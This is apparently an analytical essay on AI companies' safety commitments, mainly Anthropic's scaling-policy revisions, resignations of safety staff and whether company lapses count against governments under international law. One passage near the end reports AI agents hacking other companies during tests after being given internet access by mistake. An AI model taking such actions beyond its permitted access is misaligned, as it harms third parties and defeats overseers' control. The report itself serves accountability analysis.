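The new Risk Reports cover public models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must say in these reports whether it believes its models' benefits justify the risks. It promises to admit when a model poses significant danger, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it decides to go ahead with a model mainly because others would create the danger anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

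Under version 3.0, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework".

The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards and similar work. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", but there is some evidence that it takes them seriously. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It compared the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic also assessed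 this result itself, but the goal was specific enough that missing it would have been embarrassing.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to develop better filters against dangerous biological requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models came out before the results were ready. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company hoped.

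Anthropic mainly argues against acting alone, because the danger to society depends on all AI developers. If one pauses while the others carry on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. A single company may also be unable to provide some protections by itself. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

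Williams and Freund report another argument, that Anthropic might be more candid without the old rules' penalty for admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. That admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to make it.

The argument about acting alone is serious, but it depends on a guess about what a pause would do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have helped produce the collective action Anthropic wants. A report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies the release would not have the same effect. Anthropic also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". ASL-3, the one demanding standard it had tried, had been feasible at reasonable cost. Anthropic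 therefore dropped the promise because of burdens it expected but had not yet faced.

Williams and Freund point out that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for rules that bind everyone. In March, they thought its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Anthropic has since done more. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. In November, its chief executive wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation that would include speed limits. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be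 built safely.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz thinks it did. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance and accepts that holding to the old policy might have been a mistake. But he argues that being right to abandon a promise does not spare a company the consequences, especially when it should have known it would not keep the promise. Habryka agrees on both points. He calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it.

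Their strongest evidence concerns how people relied on the commitments. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast", like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, wrote that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider regulation.

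Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered him in unusual detail. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but was less sure about the other claims. He said the company intended the first policy to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. He conceded that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

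Thomas also revealed that staff could see discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 after that, and version 2.2 still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy. Mowshowitz says the board approved the new policy only "very recently" before its release, but people outside the company relied on the promise for a year after people inside had begun to consider replacing it.

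Williams and Freund are more forgiving. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they note that it did not lower any existing safeguard. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

By the definitions used here, version 3.0 was an open revision, not a breach. Anthropic gave public notice and detailed reasons, and the policy had always allowed amendments. Anthropic's right to amend the policy is a weaker defence, because its own staff told people that the promise would hold when it became inconvenient. Kaplan denied that Anthropic was making any kind of "U-turn", but it plainly made one on pausing. Anyone who took a job or held back criticism because of the promise to pause has a fair complaint,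 even though Anthropic never broke the rule while it was in force.

The Seoul commitments complicate this verdict because Anthropic can rewrite its own policy but can't rewrite the Seoul text's promise to halt by itself. Similarly, Russia could revoke its ratification of the test ban without cancelling the steps agreed in 2000. If Anthropic released a model whose risks it admitted were intolerable, and justified the release by saying that competitors were no better, governments could call that a breach. Anthropic's best defence would be the sentence in the Seoul text that allows signatories' approaches to evolve.

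### Four more versions and a threshold crossed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added a statement that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even when the appendix did not require it. Anthropic added this because readers had found the text unclear, but the statement promises nothing definite. Version 3.2 improved the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons from models that significantly help expert teams to models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. The new threshold is clearer but probably harder to reach.

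Version 3.4, from 8 July, changed who may read the full Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic had promised to share them unredacted with all staff who have regular security clearance, and had presented this as a check on what it withheld from the public. It now promises unredacted copies to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The new version also requires Anthropic to publicly disclose every redaction.

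The same version redefined the threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and progress is likely to accelerate further. Cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes do not count. Anthropic explained the change in the changelog, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy. Anthropic made these revisions openly, but it changed the threshold while its models were approaching it.

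METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. After reading METR's published findings, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that they had crossed it.

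On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models and rate of progress it expected, not on observations of its current models. This supports the argument that a company will be more candid when an admission harms it less, although securities law also gives companies strong reasons to disclose such information. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and noted that readers could not check the forecasts behind the decision. METR's findings were also hard to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

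Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Version 3.4, still current in mid-November, commits the company to security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and further reports. Only the appendix could require a delay, and with OpenAI and Google close behind, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The appendix does not seem to have required this, so the pause was probably the company's own choice.

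The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of abandoning its promises to pause and removing "key tripwires" for AI that improves itself. The charge about pausing is correct. The charge about tripwires is half right, because Anthropic removed the lower of its two research thresholds but kept a version of the higher one. Reaching that higher threshold now leads mainly to more monitoring and reporting.

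### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses on competitors

OpenAI added a clause about competitors when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic had widened its own exception. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

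Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Once one dangerous model is widely available, a company can argue that a second adds little to the overall risk, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more. The duty to acknowledge the change is more useful, because outsiders can then see when the company made the decision and criticise it. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it published the new framework, but it judged both models to be below the level at which the clause would apply.

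The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used looser wording. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society much less good if only some developers adopt them. It added that Google's own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is close to the position Anthropic took a year later. Google had never promised to pause as firmly as Anthropic had, so it had less to take back, but outsiders also had less to hold it to.

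### One dangerous model and a careless rival

Suppose a company builds a model that can give someone with a basic science degree serious help in making a biological weapon, and a rival has already released a similar model with much weaker safeguards. The company's obligations depend on which policy it is following.

| Policy | What the company must normally do | What the rival's release changes |
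|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Pause or delay until the required safeguards are ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Have the required safeguards before training further or releasing | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Nothing |
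| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards before release | OpenAI may relax them if it meets its four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Approve a case for the model's safety before general release | Google may decide not to adopt some safeguards that others have not adopted |

In this example, Anthropic's latest policy is stricter than the one it replaced, and stricter than OpenAI's. But Anthropic has to change little to keep this promise, because it already had these protections in place. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could no longer provide them.

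The result is different if the model's dangerous ability is to automate AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards or publicly decide to use its exception. Under version 3.4, it can follow its own plans, publish its assessment of the risk and carry on. If the rival had been careful, and Anthropic had strong evidence of this, Anthropic would have had to match the rival's safeguards or delay. Anthropic therefore has less of a duty to delay when its competitors are careless, and it judges for itself how careful they are.

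## Safety staff who left and said their companies were racing

Outsiders can compare two versions of a scaling policy, but they can't see whether a company follows either one. System cards don't record how much computing power a safety team asked for and received, or which warnings managers overruled. Some employees know these things but have good reasons to keep quiet while they work for the company, so the public depends heavily on people who have just resigned.

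### What a resignation can prove

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that become the employee's own after a set period. Anyone who holds shares gains when the company looks good, so their praise is weak evidence. Criticism from someone who has just given up shares is more believable, because few people would lose money to say something they don't mean.

However, the sacrifice only shows that the person is sincere, and a sincere person can still be wrong or not in a position to know. The head of a safety team knows whether the team got the computing power it was promised, while someone who trains models may know little more about this than a careful outsider.

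Former staff have said that a company broke a specific promise, that its priorities moved from safety to products, or that the whole industry is reckless. Only the allegation of a broken promise bears directly on the third premise, because a company can change its priorities without having promised to keep them, and whether a race is reckless depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Most of the famous AI resignation statements don't allege a broken promise.

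### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, so some may have joined OpenAI partly because of this promise.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. On 17 May Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His best-known complaint was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that it reached 6 million people. In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike was well placed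 to judge the company's priorities, but he did not say that it had broken the 20% promise.

Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune on 21 May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. He cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. Anonymous sources risk less than someone who signs a statement, and readers cannot check their motives. But there were several of them, and their account fits Leike's.

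If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise. The promise was worded to run over four years, so the company could in theory have given the team very little at first and caught up by 2027. It gave up that defence when it disbanded the team after ten months.

Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the promise. Altman answered on 1 August that the company was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as the original promise, but that was for work on superintelligence, and "safety efforts" could include filters for products already on sale. He seems to have quietly revised the promise after it was reportedly broken.

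### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

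Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity, but Piper then published company documents that included such provisions and had his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but his refusal is still good evidence of his sincerity because he expected to lose them at the time.

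The agreements also make it harder to tell why people who left OpenAI earlier stayed silent. Some may have had no complaints, while others may have been protecting their savings, since a former employee could hardly report a broken promise without disparaging the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and let staff raise concerns in public.

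Kokotajlo also made one checkable allegation. He told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied using the model there, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The tests took place in 2022, before the companies made their promises to governments, so they broke an internal rule rather than a public commitment. But the episode shows that an insider can be right about a lapse that a company denies.

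### Warnings about the race

Staff who left later made broader charges. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, said in January 2025 that he had left two months earlier and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that even a responsible lab could find itself racing against others that cut corners. Adler later accused OpenAI of failing to meet a specific commitment over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the evidence was in public documents.

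Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, but gave no examples. Fifteen days later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though Sharma had not said that he was leaving because of the policy. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week as Sharma over the company's priorities, specifically its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

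### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

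Coxon also said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. He thought private companies should not decide alone to build self-improving AI. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

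Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, which could give him a reason to disparage a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He did not accuse the company of breaking its word. He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

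Coxon mainly criticizes the first premise, the custodian's claim to be fit. By his account, people at Anthropic believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves, despite the risk. Many would-be custodians could say the same. He understood this reasoning and rejected it, much as some critics reject any state's claim to hold nuclear weapons responsibly. The Inquirer (2026) found his departure especially striking because Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity.

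### Colleagues and companies respond

Several people who still worked at the companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's old promise to pause and now leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar posts, including one from Anna Wang of Anthropic, who said such fears were common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also thought Coxon was right.

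These replies are good evidence that many researchers are frightened, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. They also support Coxon's claim that the industry had been less than candid. If executives describe the danger more calmly in public than in private, outsiders have less reason to trust what their companies publish about it, even when no promise has been broken.

Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, while OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

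In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also defended Anthropic's record, writing that it had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". But paddo points out that Amodei's proposal would not halt training, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Amodei accepted most of the diagnosis but did not concede that Anthropic should stop or that it had broken any promise.

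### Reasons for doubt

People who resign are a biased sample, since satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying. But some employees who remain are also concerned about the race. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, has 1,171 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. It warns that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. The signatories are also self-selected, however, and their statement doesn't accuse any company of breaking a promise.

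Some witnesses join competitors, which gain when the witnesses' former employer looks careless. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after criticising OpenAI. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman note in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic began when OpenAI employees left over safety concerns. That is a reason to look for corroboration of their claims, although a researcher who thinks one company is careless would naturally prefer to work for one that seems more careful. This concern doesn't apply to Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry.

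Critics also questioned how much Coxon could have learned at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Mills says he was there for four months. Either period is short, and he worked on pretraining, so he would be a weak witness to a long decline in Anthropic's standards. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan is better evidence, because making one is close to his job.

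The disagreement about risk is harder to resolve. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim that humanity faces extinction soon "absolutely preposterous". Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, takes the concern seriously but objects to treating it as a dated forecast. Evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack, for example, doesn't show how likely AI is to kill everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny will see nothing reckless in the race, but can still agree that OpenAI should have given its researchers the computing power it promised them.

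### Whether foreign governments have used the testimony

No foreign government or parliament appears to have cited these resignations as evidence that an AI company, or the United States, broke its word. The clearest official responses came from American politicians. The five senators used the reports about OpenAI to demand answers in 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns in September 2026 while announcing a bill to pause AI development. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety the same week, but the Associated Press does not connect his remark with Coxon.

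One foreign appeal relies directly on the testimony. The editor-in-chief of forumNordic, a publication that promotes Nordic innovation, cited Coxon and Hubinger and demanded that Nordic scientists independently confirm or refute their claims. The appeal has no official standing.

Foreign officials may find this testimony hard to use. Coxon complained about the whole industry and identified no promise to another country, and OpenAI did not make its 20% promise to any government. The British parliamentarians who accused Google, by contrast, could cite the Seoul commitments.

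## Whether a company's lapse counts against its government

Companies broke the promises described so far. Google published its report late, and OpenAI's managers decided how much computing power their safety team got. Anyone who wants to hold the United States responsible has to establish the fourth premise, that the breach is the custodian's own. International law has detailed rules on when a private act counts as a state's. These rules are a good place to start because judges have long had to decide which of a government's excuses to accept, even though hardly any complaint about AI will reach an international court.

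### Acts that count as a state's own

A state is legally responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches a duty it owed. The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, treated these as separate requirements in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

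As a general rule, a company's acts are not attributed to the United States just because the company is registered in Delaware or employs Americans. The commission wanted to limit a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation, and to recognise that private people act on their own account. There are exceptions, and four articles matter most here.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
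|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any organ of the state, at any level of government | A decree by the region of Sicily counted as an act of Italy |
| 5 | Any body, even a private company, that the law empowers to use governmental authority | A railway company's police work counts, but its ticket sales do not |
| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A government sends "volunteers" on a mission in a neighbouring country |
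| 11 | Anyone whose act the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | Iran's leaders approved the seizure of the American embassy in 1979 and kept the hostages |

Article 8 causes the most argument. In the 1980s the United States paid and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To hold it responsible for the contras' violations, Nicaragua had to show that it had effective control of the particular operations in which they occurred. A later tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control" over armed groups, although it was deciding a different legal question. Under either test, a government contract or a subsidy for data centres falls far short of making the United States responsible for an AI company's acts. A separate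 and easier way to establish responsibility is to show that the government instructed the company, provided the instructions concerned the specific act at issue.

Politicians often praise what their companies do abroad, but under Article 11 praise alone doesn't make the state responsible. The state must clearly accept the conduct as its own.

Under Article 4, California is part of the United States, so the federal government could not disown a wrong committed by the state's attorney general. By the same logic, it could cite his lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that the United States polices its companies, even if the White House had little to do with the suit.

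### The duty to restrain others

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop someone else. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that navies had swept and regarded as safe. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from a law institute at New York University, puts the toll at 45 dead and 42 wounded. The International Court of Justice did not find out who had laid the mines. Albania had only a few launches and motor boats, and Britain could not prove its claim that Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance.

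The court held Albania responsible anyway, by 11 votes to 5. It found that Albania must have known about the mines, because anyone laying them would have been visible from the coast. Albania warned nobody, although a lookout post reported the British ships two hours before the first explosion. The judges relied partly on every state's general duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. They also allowed a foreign victim to rely on circumstantial evidence that points to a single conclusion, because a government controls its own territory and the victim may be unable to get direct evidence.

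The other classic case, recorded in the UN's *Trail smelter case* (UNRIAA, 1952), involved a Canadian company whose smelter in Canada sent damaging fumes into the United States. The two governments agreed in 1935 to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed to answer for the damage and the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the company's acts were Canada's.

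Lawyers call the modern form of this duty due diligence. A state must take the measures reasonably open to it, and it isn't responsible merely because harm occurred. The International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in a July 2025 advisory opinion. Some governments had argued that emissions by private companies were not attributable to states. The court replied that this question "does not arise", because a state that fails to regulate its companies is responsible for its own failure to do so.

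This is the most useful passage in international law for a critic of the United States, because it overcomes the defence that the company, rather than the government, caused the harm. But the court was applying environmental duties supported by decades of treaties and science. No treaty requires states to prevent harm from frontier models, so the critic would have to persuade a court that the general duty to prevent serious harm abroad covers software.

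### When a state's word binds it

Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The next year, while the cases were pending, French leaders said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. A note to New Zealand had hedged this with the words "in the normal course of events". In September, Australia's attorney-general said that the French foreign minister's latest statement fell far short of a commitment. At a press conference in October, the French defence minister agreed when someone pointed out that he had not repeated the hedge.

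The International Court of Justice (1974) decided that France had bound itself. It held that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state replies or gives anything in return. Judges work out the intention from the words and the circumstances, and must read the words narrowly if they limit the state's freedom. The president had spoken for France, other governments were entitled to rely on what he said, and France had not kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration". The court closed the case because Australia had got what it asked for.

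France had never said it meant to create a legal duty, and the judges may have found one because it was convenient. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgment, observes that the court avoided deciding whether the tests were illegal, and that nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. The promise also bound France only as worded. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt with atmospheric tests.

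If a government had made Anthropic's promise to pause, it might have struggled to revoke it. In 2006 the International Law Commission advised that a state may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Anthropic's policy always allowed amendments, which would count in the company's favour, but critics have a good deal of evidence that people relied on it.

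However, this rule applies to states, and a company's policy creates no duty under international law. The White House also didn't make the 2023 commitments an American promise by announcing them. The text sets out what seven companies will do, and the president didn't guarantee their compliance by announcing it, especially since judges must read such statements narrowly under the rule.

### What space law does differently

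Governments can close this gap by treaty, as they did for outer space in 1967. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate there, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. As a compromise, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty allows companies to operate in space but makes each state bear international responsibility for its "national activities", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must also authorise and continuously supervise its companies' activities.

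In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, had four tiny satellites launched on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused permission. Under an ordinary rule of attribution, the United States could have dismissed this as a private company's act, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty made it responsible. Regulators therefore had good reason to pursue Swarm, which agreed that December to pay $900,000. If a similar treaty covered frontier models and required safety reports, a missing Google report would automatically count against the United States, and the government would monitor Google's reporting much more closely.

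### Google's late report

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public 22 days before it published a model card. The delay isn't attributable to the United States. Google is not an organ of the state, and no law gives it governmental authority over safety reports. There is no sign that an official told Google to wait, or that the government later adopted the delay as its own. Google had made one of its promises to the US government, so the government seems to have been wronged by the delay rather than responsible for it.

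The United States does not seem to have broken any duty of its own either. It never promised other countries that Google would report on time. Due diligence requires states to try to prevent serious harm, and nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone abroad. If it had, a victim could also have questioned Britain's conduct, because Google DeepMind is based in London. The British Parliament, 60 of whose members accused Google of a breach of trust, could have required the report by law.

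The argument from due diligence would be much stronger if an American company's model attacked computers in another country. The International Bar Association's September 2026 article *Artificial intelligence* reports that after OpenAI admitted its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents had also hacked companies during tests. The testers had given the agents internet access by mistake. The US government has therefore known about the danger since the summer, and a foreign victim of the next incident could ask what it had done in response. The government could point, for example, to the 9 October announcement by the president's AI task force that developers must report security incidents, which The Straits Times reported. The victim might reply that requiring developers to report attacks does little to prevent them.

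### The model kept from British testers

There is a stronger case for attributing to the United States Anthropic's failure to give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release. The request to withhold new models came from a White House office, so it was an act of the United States under Article 4, even though the office only asked. The International Law Commission treats even informal guidance to private companies as an act of the state, and cites a 1988 trade dispute in which Japan had used such guidance to influence its chipmakers' exports.

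To attribute Anthropic's own conduct to the United States under Article 8, Britain would have to show that the company held back this particular model because officials told it to. Stan relays Politico's view that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but the company declined to comment. Kelly counted two occasions in a month when Anthropic had not submitted a model, which suggests a policy but does not show who set it. Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and the date of the request itself is unknown.

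Some circumstantial evidence links the government to the lapse. When the administration reportedly changed its mind in October, The Straits Times wrote that developers could share models with Britain without "running afoul" of it, which implies that sharing them had carried that risk before. After the June ban, a request from Washington was also hard to distinguish from an instruction. If the request came before the launch and covered Mythos 5.1, the lapse could probably be attributed to the government.

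Outsiders may never find out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the same White House office declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. The Corfu Channel judgment allows inferences when one side controls the evidence, but only if they lead to a single conclusion, and Anthropic might have had its own reasons.

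The American request was unfriendly but probably lawful. Even with full proof, Britain would have no legal claim, because no treaty entitles it to test American models. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on testing AI together, but such memoranda are normally political and not legally binding. The Seoul commitments give Britain no firm right to test the models either. Washington's stated aim of securing US systems first is legitimate, though an ally would understandably resent coming second.

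### Many hands

Most people who lose trust in a government ask whose fault something was, without checking whether the government broke international law. Fault is hard to assign in frontier AI because so many people contribute to each decision.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where dozens of officials may shape a policy and none feels responsible for the result. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets every individual off. He wanted to judge each person separately, by whether they contributed to the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

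People at AI companies can blame others for a lapse. Safety researchers say that executives set the priorities, as Leike said when he left OpenAI. Executives say that their competitors leave them no choice, and Anthropic's scaling policy includes this reasoning.

Companies also point to the lack of regulation. The International Bar Association's article notes that in September Altman said OpenAI would welcome safety requirements for frontier labs, and Amodei said development needed to slow down. The article also says the Trump administration had largely dismantled its predecessor's AI safeguards in 2025. But officials can blame the companies in turn, as one did in July when he said release decisions rested entirely with them.

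Some of these excuses are better than others. Thompson did not accept that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excuses a person from responsibility. The person still did it, although the prospect of a worse replacement may help justify the choice. A company that has consistently asked for rules can fairly complain that they are absent, but OpenAI opposed California's law before asking the state to strengthen it.

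Governments have some grounds for claiming ignorance. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in the same article, says the institutions responsible for safety lack the companies' expertise and knowledge of what happens inside the models. This might excuse a regulator for missing a particular flaw, but it doesn't excuse a government for failing to hire people who could find it.

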